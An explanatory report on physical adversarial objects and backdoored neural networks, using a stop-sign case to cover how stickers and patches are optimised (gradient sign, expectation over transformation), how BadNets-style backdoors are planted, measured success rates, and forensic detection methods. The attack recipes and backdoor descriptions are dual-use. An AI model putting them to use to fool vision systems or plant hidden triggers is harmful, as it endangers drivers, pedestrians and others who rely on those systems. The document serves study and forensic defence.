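# Physical adversarial examples and backdoors in neural networks: how each is made, detected and traced

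## What can make a neural network fail, and what can an investigator examine?

A neural network is a computer program that learns its task from examples. Programmers write the learning procedure, which produces a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine most of what the finished network does. Companies use neural networks to recognise objects in camera images, write text and steer machines.

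Some failures are caused by attackers. An attacker can show a trained network an input designed to fool it. If the input is a physical object that works through a camera or other sensor, such as a sticker or a garment, it is called an adversarial object. An attacker can also plant a backdoor before anyone uses the network. A backdoor, often called a trojan, is a hidden rule that makes the network misbehave when a chosen trigger is present. Model forensics is the work of finding out, after a failure, what went wrong in or around the model and whether anyone caused it.

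### A stop sign with a sticker on it

Suppose a car drives through a junction without stopping. Its camera system classified the stop sign, which has a sticker on it, as a speed limit sign. At least three things could have caused the error.

The sticker may carry a pattern that somebody computed to fool this model, while the model itself is what its developers meant to build. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) trained a road-sign classifier on ordinary pictures of American signs, used its weights to compute black and white stickers, and put the stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier returned "Speed Limit 45" for every picture they took from fixed positions between 5 and 40 feet away, and for 84.8% of the video frames they sampled from a moving car. They cropped each picture to the sign by hand, a step a real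 car would have to automate.

Alternatively, the sticker may be ordinary, and the model may contain a backdoor that reacts to it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign detector to behave normally except when a small yellow square appeared on a stop sign. They then stuck a standard yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. Because of this training, the detector labelled the stop sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

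The model may also have made an ordinary error in which the sticker played no part or only an accidental one. Gu and colleagues also trained a version of their detector without a backdoor, and it correctly labelled only 87.8% of clean stop signs. With the yellow square on the sign, that fell to 81.3%, so a plain sticker slightly lowers accuracy even when the model has no backdoor. Some ordinary errors are systematic enough for an attacker to exploit without planting anything. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, gives the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds.

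An investigator can't tell from a sticker's appearance whether it is an adversarial example or a backdoor trigger. Eykholt and colleagues designed their adversarial stickers to look like graffiti, which most people ignore on a road sign. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who plants a backdoor can choose any trigger, so it can be even less noticeable than a computed pattern. Normal accuracy on clean images doesn't rule out a backdoor either. In one of Gu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor replaced the correct label with a random wrong one when a sign carried a yellow square. The detector still classified 87.8% of clean stop signs correctly, the same share as a detector without the backdoor, but only 0.8% of stop signs with the square.

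### How a network computes and learns

The two attacks leave their traces in different places, and to see why, one needs a rough picture of what is inside a model. A digital image is a long list of numbers, usually three for each pixel. A network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds some further learned numbers called biases (which can be counted among the weights), and applies a simple function to the result, for example one that turns every negative number into zero. Gu and colleagues write this as

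aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where aᵢ is the output of layer i, wᵢ and bᵢ are its weights and biases, and φ is the simple function. The outputs aᵢ are the activations. The weights stay the same from one image to the next, while the activations are different for every image. The last layer produces one probability for each possible label, say 0.90 for "stop", 0.07 for "speed limit" and 0.03 for "warning". The label with the highest probability is the network's answer, and that probability is its confidence.

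Training is the search for good weights. Developers usually start with random weights and a large set of correctly labeled images. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the network is on each image. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the correct label is "stop" and the network gives it a probability of 0.90, the loss is about 0.11. If the probability is 0.10, the loss is about 2.30. The training program then computes the gradient, which lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many images, often millions of times. The aim is to minimize the total loss over all the training images, but finding the best weights is too hard in practice, so developers settle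 for good ones.

Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the weights of an already trained model, usually with fewer examples and for a narrower task. Sometimes only the last few layers change. Fine-tuning saves a lot of computation, but whoever made the starting model, honest or not, has influenced the result. Inference is the use of the finished network, which takes an input, computes its activations with fixed weights, and produces an answer. Language models work the same way. Their input is text cut into short pieces, and their output is a probability for each possible next piece.

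The gradient is also the attacker's main tool. During training, the images stay fixed and the weights change. To make an adversarial sticker, an attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss for the label "speed limit" depends on the sticker's colours, and adjusts the colours until that loss is low. This changes only the sticker, so the model's weights are the same after the incident as before. A backdoor, by contrast, is in the weights, and was there before the car reached the junction.

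NIST (2025), the American standards institute, calls an attack on a deployed model "evasion" and an attack during training "poisoning". It also notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the model receives in use, because a backdoor does nothing until somebody presents the trigger. An investigator should therefore expect a suspicious object at the scene under either kind of attack, so finding one is little reason to favour adversarial optimisation over a backdoor as the explanation.

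### How to measure an attack

Researchers describe an attack with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model answers correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

Suppose an investigator photographs a clean stop sign from 100 positions and the model gets 90 of the pictures right, a clean accuracy of 90%. The investigator then adds the sticker and repeats the photographs from the same positions, and the model labels 76 of them "speed limit". The simplest attack success rate is 76%. But four of those 76 come from positions where the model was wrong even without the sticker. Eykholt and colleagues leave such pictures out to be sure that the sticker caused the error. By their formula the rate is 72 out of 90, or 80%. The two rates are close here, but they can differ widely for a model with poor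 clean accuracy, so it helps to check which formula each study used before comparing their figures.

A successful backdoor has a high attack success rate and barely reduces clean accuracy. Gu and colleagues trained a detector to misclassify stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a yellow square on them. It did so for 90.3% of those signs, and its clean accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. A customer who tested it on ordinary signs would have had no reason to suspect anything was wrong.

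Both measures are rates, but an incident usually involves a single failure. To estimate a rate, the investigator needs the sticker, the model that was running at the time, and a way to test them together again under similar conditions, any of which may be missing.

### Where model forensics came from

In *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, Baggili and Behzadan (2019) observed that work on AI safety was largely about preventing failures, and argued that somebody would also have to investigate them afterwards, to a standard that courts and insurers could accept. They defined AI forensics as the scientific and legal tools for extracting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI systems. By their account, an investigation has to establish what sequence of events led to the failure, where it took place, whether anyone acted maliciously, who is responsible, and whether anybody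 could have prevented it. They divided the field according to whether the fault might lie in the training, the hardware and software that host the system, the application around it, or the model itself. The stop-sign case could involve any of these. For instance, cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in a computer's memory, which could cause a failure unrelated to the stickers on the sign.

A year later, Schneider and Breitinger (2020), in *Towards AI Forensics*, asked whether an AI system under suspicion caused an incident, and why. They were interested in systems that are "malicious by design". In their example, somebody buys a delivery drone, alters it so that it drops a parcel on a person, and then restores the original settings to hide what happened. They mention adversarial stickers as another way to misuse such a drone but set them aside as already well researched, which leaves out half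 of the stop-sign problem. They also point out that if a system keeps learning while in use, its training data includes whatever it encounters in operation. An adversarial sticker could therefore change the weights of such a system.

Edwards, McCullough and colleagues (2022), in *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics*, list both physical adversarial samples and backdoors as threats. They imagine a hospital model that helps decide which patients need surgery and suddenly starts to give bad advice. An attacker may have replaced the model or gradually poisoned it, or the model may have been malicious from the start, with the malicious part dormant. But an update may also have changed a software library, the code that prepares the inputs may have a new fault, or developers may have added input features that made the model less accurate. An investigator who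 sets out to find an attacker can easily overlook these non-malicious causes.

*Model Forensics in AI-Native Wireless Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes forensics from security defence. A defence should stop or weaken an attack, while forensics begins after something has gone wrong and has to reach conclusions that other people can reproduce and audit. The paper divides forensic work into six categories, placing adversarial inputs under the study of poor performance and backdoors under the study of hidden malicious functions. This division is slightly awkward for the stop sign, because nobody knows at the outset which category the case belongs to.

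### What the investigator can reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, avoid this problem by sorting investigations by what the investigator can access. White-box access means having the weights, the training data and the software that produced the model. Grey-box access means having records of the system in use, such as logs, recorded inputs and settings, but not the weights or the training data. Black-box access means seeing only the system's inputs and outputs. (Schneider and Breitinger had used the same three terms, but their grey box was a compiled model whose memory use the investigator can observe.) Real cases are often mixed. For example, an investigator may have the weights but not the training data.

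In the stop-sign case, the company that trained the model has white-box access. A firm that runs a fleet of the cars may have grey-box access. The police at the junction have black-box access at best, although they probably have the sticker. If they put it back on the sign, drove an identical car past and saw the same error, they would have good evidence that the sticker matters. They would still not know whether somebody had optimised the sticker to fool the model or trained the model to react to it.

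Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide an investigation into collection, preservation, analysis and reporting, and argue that an investigator's access limits what can be done at each stage. They illustrate this with an invented incident in which an AI financial assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that made the model links the behaviour with high confidence to poisoned fine-tuning examples. The firm that deployed the assistant works from its logs, finds that a suspicious document in the assistant's database doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, and reaches medium confidence. The regulator can show that the harm is systematic but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or its inputs, and learns that the provider has since updated the model. The possible causes also include a null hypothesis, that a model working as built produced a harmful output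 without any attack. Nobody has yet tested the process on a collection of real investigations, so these confidence levels are informed guesses.

The evidence in a case like the stop sign can be in at least seven places. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank digital evidence by how quickly it disappears, and the table broadly follows their order. Their ranking doesn't include physical objects, which the table puts first.

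| Place | What it may contain | Who usually has it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object | The pattern or trigger itself | Whoever secures the scene | Until it wears off or somebody removes it |
| Activations | How the model processed the image it got wrong | Nobody, unless the system was recording them | Often less than one request |
| Recorded inputs | The camera frames that reached the model | The operator | Only as long as the system keeps them |
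| Logs | Times, answers, software versions | The operator | Depends on the logging settings |
| Weights | A backdoor, if there is one | The developer | Stable, though an update may replace the copy in use |
| Training data | Poisoned examples | The developer or a data supplier | The most stable of all |
| Code and settings | Changes to training, input preparation or deployment | The developer, partly the operator | Stable where developers keep old versions |

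Investigators can examine the evidence in the table that disappears fastest only if somebody arranged to record it beforehand. The weights and training data could best explain the cause, but the developer usually holds them, out of reach of the people who first noticed the harm. Investigators can sometimes recover a model from the memory of the machine that ran it.

Investigators also need methods for analysing the traces they obtain. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) listed the traces left by each stage of an AI system's life, from planning to use, and judged which forensic questions existing methods could answer. Established methods can show whether somebody replaced the model during deployment. Finding alterations in a large training set needs adapted methods, because current automated tools are too unreliable. No methods yet exist for working out what a model was for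 from the model itself, its checkpoints (copies saved during training) and its code. The researchers add that investigators can rarely tell from behaviour alone whether a property of a model is deliberate or incidental, which is what they need to know about the stop sign.

Edwards and colleagues recommend that developers store offline a cryptographic hash of every model they release, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. An investigator can then easily check whether the model file in the car has changed since release. If its hash doesn't match the stored one, the file was changed by an attack or by a legitimate update that nobody recorded. If the hashes match, the car was running the released model, but that model could still contain a backdoor if an attacker poisoned the training data before the hash was computed.

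## How is a physical object made to fool a neural network?

To make a sticker that fools a network, an attacker usually starts with an image file and looks for a small change to its pixels that produces a wrong answer. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of such attacks, write the problem as

maximise D(F(x), F(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where x is the original image, δ is the change, F is the network, and D measures how far the network's output moves. The limit ε keeps the change small enough that people don't notice it.

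### Following the gradient

An attacker with white-box access can find a good δ by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values instead of the weights. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2014, then takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

L(x, y) is the loss for the image x and its correct label y, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of that loss with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction for each pixel value, +1 or −1, so every value moves by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label computes the loss for that label and moves the pixel values in the direction that lowers it. Stronger methods take many smaller steps and keep each pixel value within ε of its original value.

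A toy classifier shows why this works. Suppose it looks at three pixels, each between 0 and 1, and computes the score

s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 1.2

The classifier outputs "stop" if its score s is positive and "speed limit" otherwise. The image (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) has a score of 0.3, so the output is "stop". Raising the loss for "stop" means lowering the score, so the attacker lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. Changing each pixel by ε = 0.06 gives (0.44, 0.46, 0.24), which has a score of −0.06, so the output becomes "speed limit".

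The score fell by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, or 0.06 × 6 = 0.36. A real image has far more than three numbers, which helps the attacker a lot. If a linear classifier has 30,000 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.01, the sizes add up to 300. An ε of 0.004, about one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale, then moves the score by 1.2. Random noise of the same strength would typically move it by only about 0.007, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel. Deep networks aren't linear, but they are often close enough to linear over small changes for the same method to work. Guo and colleagues show a photograph of a robin that a standard network recognised with 98.23% confidence but mislabelled after changes of at most 4 steps out of 255 per pixel.

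### Why a printed pattern often stops working

All of this assumes that the network receives exactly the numbers the attacker computed. The printer, the lighting and the camera all change a printed pattern before it reaches the network, and it may appear rotated, tilted, or only a few dozen pixels wide.

Distance alone can make the attack fail. Suppose the camera in the toy example is so far away that the three pixels blur into one average colour. The original image becomes (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), with a score of 0.40. The adversarial one becomes (0.38, 0.38, 0.38), with a score of 0.32, and the classifier still answers "stop". The attack depended on changing neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, and blurring averages those changes out. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of patches,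 since a patch's colours mix whenever it shrinks in the image, and the fine detail that the attack relied on disappears.

The attacker also can't repaint the sky behind the sign. Physical attacks therefore mostly give up on changing the whole image invisibly, and make large changes to one region. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, write a patched image as

x_adv = m ⊙ δ + (1 − m) ⊙ x

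where the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Inside the mask the image shows the patch's colours δ, and outside it shows the original scene.

### Optimising for many views at once

The standard way to make a patch survive the camera is expectation over transformation, usually shortened to EOT. The attacker stops looking for a pattern that works in one exact image, and looks for one with a low average loss over many random views. With the usual extra terms for colour and smoothness, the objective is

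minimise over p: E[ L_adv( f( T(x ⊕ p) ) ) ] + α · TV(p) + β · NPS(p)

Here p is the patch, x ⊕ p is a photograph x with the patch pasted in, T is a random transformation such as a rotation or a change in brightness, and f is the network. E is the average over many photographs and many draws of T. L_adv is low when the attack succeeds. To make a classifier give any wrong answer, L_adv can be the network's raw score for the correct label. A detector draws boxes around the objects it finds and gives each box a confidence. To hide an object from a detector, L_adv can be the highest confidence of any box.

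At each step the attacker's program pastes in the current patch, applies a few random transformations, runs the network on each result, and averages the gradients with respect to the patch's colours. Averaging favours changes that help from most angles, because those that help from one angle and hurt from another cancel out. Ji and colleagues draw four transformations per step, with rotations of up to 15 degrees either way, scaling and contrast changes of up to 10%, and brightness changes of up to 20%. More draws would make the patch more robust but require proportionally more computation.

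TV stands for total variation, which adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(p) = Σ √( (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

A high TV means a speckled patch, so penalising it favours smooth areas that a camera can still resolve. NPS is the non-printability score. One common form takes each pixel's distance to the nearest colour c in a set C that the printer can reproduce:

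NPS(p) = Σ min over c in C of ‖pᵢ,ⱼ − c‖

The numbers α and β set how much the attacker cares about each penalty.

The terms of the objective don't seem to matter equally. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, reconstructed real scenes as three-dimensional computer models, placed patches in them, and varied one term at a time. Without EOT, a patch that worked in the view used to design it failed in almost every other view. Strong EOT substantially widened the range of distances and angles at which patches worked, but strengthening it further brought no consistent gain. Most of the benefit came from geometric transformations such as rotation and perspective, and patches trained only on blur and noise hardly worked at all. The smoothness penalty helped slightly, and the printability penalty made almost no difference. However, the test used rendered images, which have no colour errors from printing,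 so it probably understates the value of the printability penalty.

Bagley and colleagues attack the blurring problem more directly. They force the patch to consist of cells of flat colour, and let the optimiser move the cells' borders as well as choose their colours. On a standard set of pedestrian photographs, their best patch cut a detector's average precision to 16%, against 25% for an older patch made without the cells. (Average precision combines how many people the detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. In these tests it is 100% without a patch, because the detector's own answers on clean images serve as the truth.)

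### From eyeglasses to whole cars

Researchers worked out the method in about three years. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial images, photographed the prints, and found that some still fooled a classifier. Sharif and colleagues (2016) put patterns on eyeglass frames to fool face recognition, and introduced the smoothness and printability terms. Lu and colleagues (2017) were sceptical, because the adversarial signs they tested mostly failed as distance and angle changed. Athalye and colleagues answered that objection with EOT and a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles. Brown and colleagues (2017) used EOT to make a sticker that works next to many objects, and Eykholt and colleagues did their stop-sign experiments in the same year. Thys and colleagues (2019) hid people from a detector by having them hold a printed cardboard square in front of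 themselves.

Since then the pattern has moved onto almost any surface a camera might see:

- For clothing, designers have to simulate wrinkles. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, describe T-shirts whose makers bent the pattern mathematically during optimisation, and natural-looking clothes designed on 3D models of the body.
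- Vehicle camouflage covers a whole car, so that some of the pattern faces the camera from any side. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports a design made in a driving simulator and applied as printed film to a 1:18 scale model. It succeeded in 66% to 73% of physical tests, depending on the type of network. That was lower than in the simulator, whose scenes didn't match the real ones closely.
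- Road posters lie flat on the asphalt. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes posters textured like the road surface that make a driving system detect an object that isn't there. They worked best from 9 to 10 metres. Closer up, the camera may not capture the whole poster, and further away the poster is too small in the image.
- Light needs no object on the sign at all. Ji and colleagues list attacks with projectors, lasers, neon light, reflected light and shadows. These can be brief and leave nothing behind, which is bad news for an investigator, but they need equipment and suitable lighting.

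Face paint can also carry the pattern, and it has had one of the more careful human tests, described below. An attacker can also change the pattern during the attack. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a car drives in front of the victim and displays patches chosen to steer the victim towards the attacker's chosen destination. In simulation this worked on 34 of 39 routes, and the researchers also tried it with a small model car.

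### How often it works in front of a camera

Ji and colleagues confined their pattern to a thin ring along a traffic sign's edge, so that it would not cover the number or arrow and would be harder for drivers to notice. The ring covers less than 10% of the image on average, and the objective includes terms for matching its colour and texture to the sign. They printed signs with the ring on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and 15 degrees to either side. The attack success rate was 78.3% on the network they had optimised against, and 43.3%, 46.7% and 51.7% on three others.

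All four networks had classified the clean prints correctly from the same positions, so the ring very probably caused the errors. But these were small paper signs photographed at arm's length and cropped before classification, and the researchers had picked samples that transferred well in digital tests. A pattern transfers if it was optimised against one network but also fools another. Most attackers don't have the weights of the system they want to fool, so they have to optimise against a substitute and rely on transfer.

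Yuan and Zhang tested more distances and angles, using three traffic signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They attached a printed patch to each object, took about 300 photographs per scene, and counted how often the network gave the patch's intended label. They tested the patches on the same network they had optimised them against, which favours the attacker.

| Distance | Viewing angle under 15° | 15° to 45° | Over 45° |
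|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | not reported |

The patches worked in 45% of photographs overall, but the same kind of patch can work in most photographs from one position and almost none from another. The 66.9% at steep angles looks odd. Different objects may have contributed to different cells of the table, but Yuan and Zhang don't explain it. An investigator who puts a suspicious sticker back on a sign and photographs it from only one position could easily rule out a sticker that did cause the failure, so the test has to cover the positions from which the car's camera captured the sign.

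Pasting the patch into photographs digitally does not reliably predict how well a real patch will work. For close views at steep angles, that method predicted a success rate of 60%, but real patches succeeded only 0.2% of the time. The three-dimensional reconstructions predicted 0%. Beyond 3 metres, though, the reconstructions overestimated the success rate, predicting 42% for nearly frontal views when the real rate was 25%. With scenes from a driving dataset, Yuan and Zhang also found that success fell off unevenly to the two sides, because a car passes a roadside sign along one path, which leaves out most other viewing directions.

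Evidence on whether patches transfer between pedestrian detectors is mixed. A detector first proposes many overlapping boxes, then deletes duplicates. Yan and colleagues suspected that attacks on the confidence scores alone leave the other stages able to recover the person. Their objective therefore has three attack terms: one lowers the confidence that a box contains a person, another pushes boxes away from the person's true position, and the third disturbs the deletion of duplicates. On the same pedestrian photographs that Bagley and colleagues used, the patches cut average precision to between 0.9% and 28.4% when the detector was the one they were optimised against. For 56 pairings of two different detectors, the range was 0.08% to 44.25%. (The paper's text and table disagree about which detector in each pair was the victim, but the range is the same either way.)

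Those results come from digital tests. In the physical test, volunteers wore 24-centimetre prints at 0.5 to 1.5 metres from the camera, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The patches worked best from 1 to 1.5 metres and when the person faced the camera. The physical test didn't vary the detector, so it doesn't show that printed patches transfer between detectors. Even 1.5 metres is very close for a surveillance camera.

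Bagley and colleagues tested patches at distances of up to 9 metres, showing them on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cutouts of celebrities to keep pose and lighting the same for each patch. Against the detector they had been optimised for, the patches generally weakened with distance, with some erratic spikes. With real people, the patches failed under most changes of position and rotation. The researchers also tried physical attacks on detectors they had not optimised against, but found the results too weak to report. In digital tests, the same patches had transferred moderately well to some detectors. Together the two studies suggest that physical transfer is much harder than digital results imply, though different patches might do better.

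Face paint shows a similar drop from simulation to reality. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) wanted a pattern that anyone could paint on to avoid face recognition in public. They used only stripes and chevrons, and optimised only the width, angle and colours. Broad stripes have little fine detail to lose, and small painting errors changed the results by less than one percentage point for most of the ten networks. The researchers painted 20 people, spending 5 to 10 minutes on each pattern, and took 1,120 photographs.

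Without paint, the networks correctly matched photographs of the same person 99.5% of the time on average. A random pattern of stripes lowered this to 94.9%, and the best optimised pattern lowered it to 80.2%, about 15 percentage points further. The same optimised pattern had cut accuracy to 26% in a simulation, where an image generator applied the paint. With that pattern physically painted on, one network still matched 97% of pairs and another only 49%. The paint lowered every network's similarity scores for photographs of the same person, but often not below the threshold for a match. Good lighting and same-day photographs made recognition unusually easy in this test, so the paint might work better against street cameras.

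### Do the attacks work on products?

Several of the painted volunteers said that their phones no longer unlocked with Face ID. These reports are anecdotal, and systematic tests on products are rare. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system in a car, but success on one system is weak evidence about others.

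The best evidence comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They drove four popular-brand cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years past signs on the roof of a parking structure. They rebuilt three published attacks meant to hide a sign from a detector, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. Because the cars' software is secret, they optimised each pattern against two public detectors and relied on it to fool the cars' systems too. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

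Across stop signs and speed-limit signs, this gave 30 combinations of attack and car, and 28 of them never worked. The other two fooled one car's stop-sign recognition in all three runs, and one of these used the attack by Eykholt and colleagues. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between models. The tests took place in sunshine at 5 miles per hour, and three runs are too few to rule out occasional successes in the other combinations.

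Wang and colleagues think one reason is that many cars store the signs they detect. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as though the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, because one correct detection is enough for the car to store the sign. An attack that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once. If an attack had an independent 80% chance of success at each of five moments, it would hide a real sign 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time and fake one 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 99.97% of the time.

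To estimate the size of this effect, the researchers measured printed attacks at different distances and calculated what a car with such a memory would do. Even with white-box access, the success rate of the attack by Eykholt and colleagues fell from 56.8% of frames to 6.6% of approaches. Another of the three attacks fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. Fake signs did much better. One design had an estimated success rate of 64.2% even against networks it wasn't optimised for. The low success rate on the four cars therefore doesn't show that they can resist fake signs, which Wang and colleagues didn't test on them.

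Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that didn't remember signs resisted all the attacks, and the one that two attacks fooled did remember them. The cars' networks may have differed too much from the public ones. Other parts of a driving system can also compensate for a detector's errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time did not affect the car's driving once tracking, planning and control were included.

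There doesn't seem to be a later test of production cars on a comparable scale, so it is unclear how vulnerable the newest systems are. Researchers staged all the attacks described above, and it is also unclear whether anyone has used an adversarial object maliciously outside research. A lack of known cases would not rule this out, because when a car misreads a sign with something like graffiti on it, the error looks much like an ordinary mistake, and few people would think to keep the sticker.

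## What evidence does an adversarial object leave?

Unless a system keeps learning in use, an adversarial sticker leaves its weights unchanged, so the hash of the model file in the car will still match that of the released model. A match is therefore no evidence against an adversarial object, but it does show that the investigator has the right model to experiment on. The sticker should affect an identical copy in a laboratory the same way it affected the model on the road.

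### Replaying the failure

A network with fixed weights gives the same activations and the same answer each time it receives the same input. If the car recorded the frames that reached the model, the investigator can feed them to a copy of the model and see whether the error recurs. If it does, the investigator has also recovered the activations, which the car probably didn't keep. If the error doesn't recur, the frames, their preparation or the model may differ from what the car used, or the fault may have been outside the model. Different chips and software versions also round numbers slightly differently, which rarely changes a confident answer but can change one where two labels were almost tied.

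A successful replay shows that the model made the error on those frames, but not that the sticker caused it. To establish the cause, the investigator needs comparison pictures of the sign without the sticker and with a plain sticker of the same size. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reports a similar comparison for vehicle-roof decals designed to stop a network from recognising the vehicles in aerial images. In simulation, a printable decal succeeded against 12.7% of the vehicles and a plain grey square of the same size succeeded against 8.2%, so much of the decal's effect may have come from covering part of the roof.

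A re-enactment that fails to reproduce an error is weak evidence that the object is harmless unless it includes many trials. Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect when they printed their decals and photographed them, but the test was too small to rule out success rates of up to 13.3%, and the simulation had predicted 12.1%. An investigator who takes 20 independent photographs of a suspicious sticker and sees no error can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 14%.

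### Which part of the image produced the answer?

An attribution map estimates how much each part of an image contributed to an answer. One common method, Grad-CAM, uses the activations of a late layer. In most image networks these form a stack of grids, called feature maps, whose cells correspond roughly to positions in the image. The investigator replays the frame, stores the feature maps Aₖ, and computes the gradient of the score for one label, such as "speed limit", with respect to every cell. Averaging the gradients over each feature map gives its importance αₖ. The attribution map is then

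M = ReLU( Σₖ αₖAₖ )

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose there are two feature maps, with importance 0.4 and −0.3. At the sticker their activations are 5 and 0, so the attribution is 0.4 × 5 = 2. At the word "STOP" they are 1 and 2, which gives 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the attribution is 0. The answer "speed limit" came mostly from the sticker.

Attribution works well on patches that make a classifier report a false object. Brown and colleagues, in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), designed theirs to be so salient that a network ignores everything else in the scene. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested attribution on 1,000 photographs with such patches. Most of the pixels with high attribution were inside the patch, and masking those pixels changed the label. However, the patches made with Brown and colleagues' method covered at least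 a quarter of the image, so an investigator could probably have found them without an attribution map.

Patches that hide an object are harder to find this way. When Shrestha and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for the label "vehicle", only 0% to 6% of the attribution was inside the decal. The decal had reduced the evidence for a vehicle beneath it while attracting little attribution itself, so an investigator who looked only for a bright spot would have missed it. Comparing the map with one for the same scene without the decal would show where the evidence had disappeared.

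### Does the pattern look unusual?

Other methods ignore the model's answer and search the image for regions that look artificial. Some use entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values in a region are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness i. A region of one flat colour has an entropy of 0 bits, and one with 16 equally common brightness values has 4 bits. Optimised patches often have high entropy, but leaves and graffiti can too.

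Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, look instead at how strongly brightness varies at several scales. Their method converts the image to grey and divides it into blocks of two by two pixels. For a block with a and b in its top row and c and d below, it computes three contrasts:

(b + d − a − c)/2, (c + d − a − b)/2, (a + d − b − c)/2

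The three contrasts measure change from left to right, from top to bottom, and along the diagonals. In a flat block all three are zero. A small checkerboard with a = d = 0.2 and b = c = 0.8 has a diagonal contrast of −0.6, while a faint one with values of 0.45 and 0.55 has only −0.1. The method combines the three contrasts into one strength (the square root of the sum of their squares), averages it over neighbouring blocks, and flags regions above a threshold of 0.17. It repeats this on half-size and quarter-size versions of the image to catch coarser patterns, adjusting the threshold at each scale. Finally, it blurs the flagged regions and runs the detector again.

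Zhang and colleagues tried this on videos of people in two kinds of adversarial clothing, one with a tiled pattern and the other with camouflage colours, using 192 frames for each. The table gives the detector's average precision for people after each method had cleaned the frames. A high number means the detector found the people again.

| What the method searches for | Tiled pattern | Camouflage |
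|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no cleaning) | 0.2% | 5.9% |
| Sharp changes between neighbouring pixels | 0.4% | 98.8% |
| High entropy | 80.4% | 92.9% |
| Patch areas, outlined by a trained network | 60.8% | 5.9% |
| Patches, located by a trained detector | 13.0% | 4.6% |
| Strong contrast at several scales | 85.9% | 19.0% |

Only the entropy method did well on both, and several methods failed almost completely on one of them. So a negative result from one of these tests is weak evidence that there was no attack.

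The designers of those clothes didn't know about the defences. In digital tests, Zhang and colleagues simulated attackers who knew about them and could adjust the pattern to each one, for example by keeping its contrast low. Against these attackers, average precision with the entropy method was only 2.3% for the tiled pattern and 0.7% for the camouflage. With the contrast method it was 15.9% and 4.7%. For patches on a flat board, average precision was 58.8% with the contrast method and 37.0% without any cleaning.

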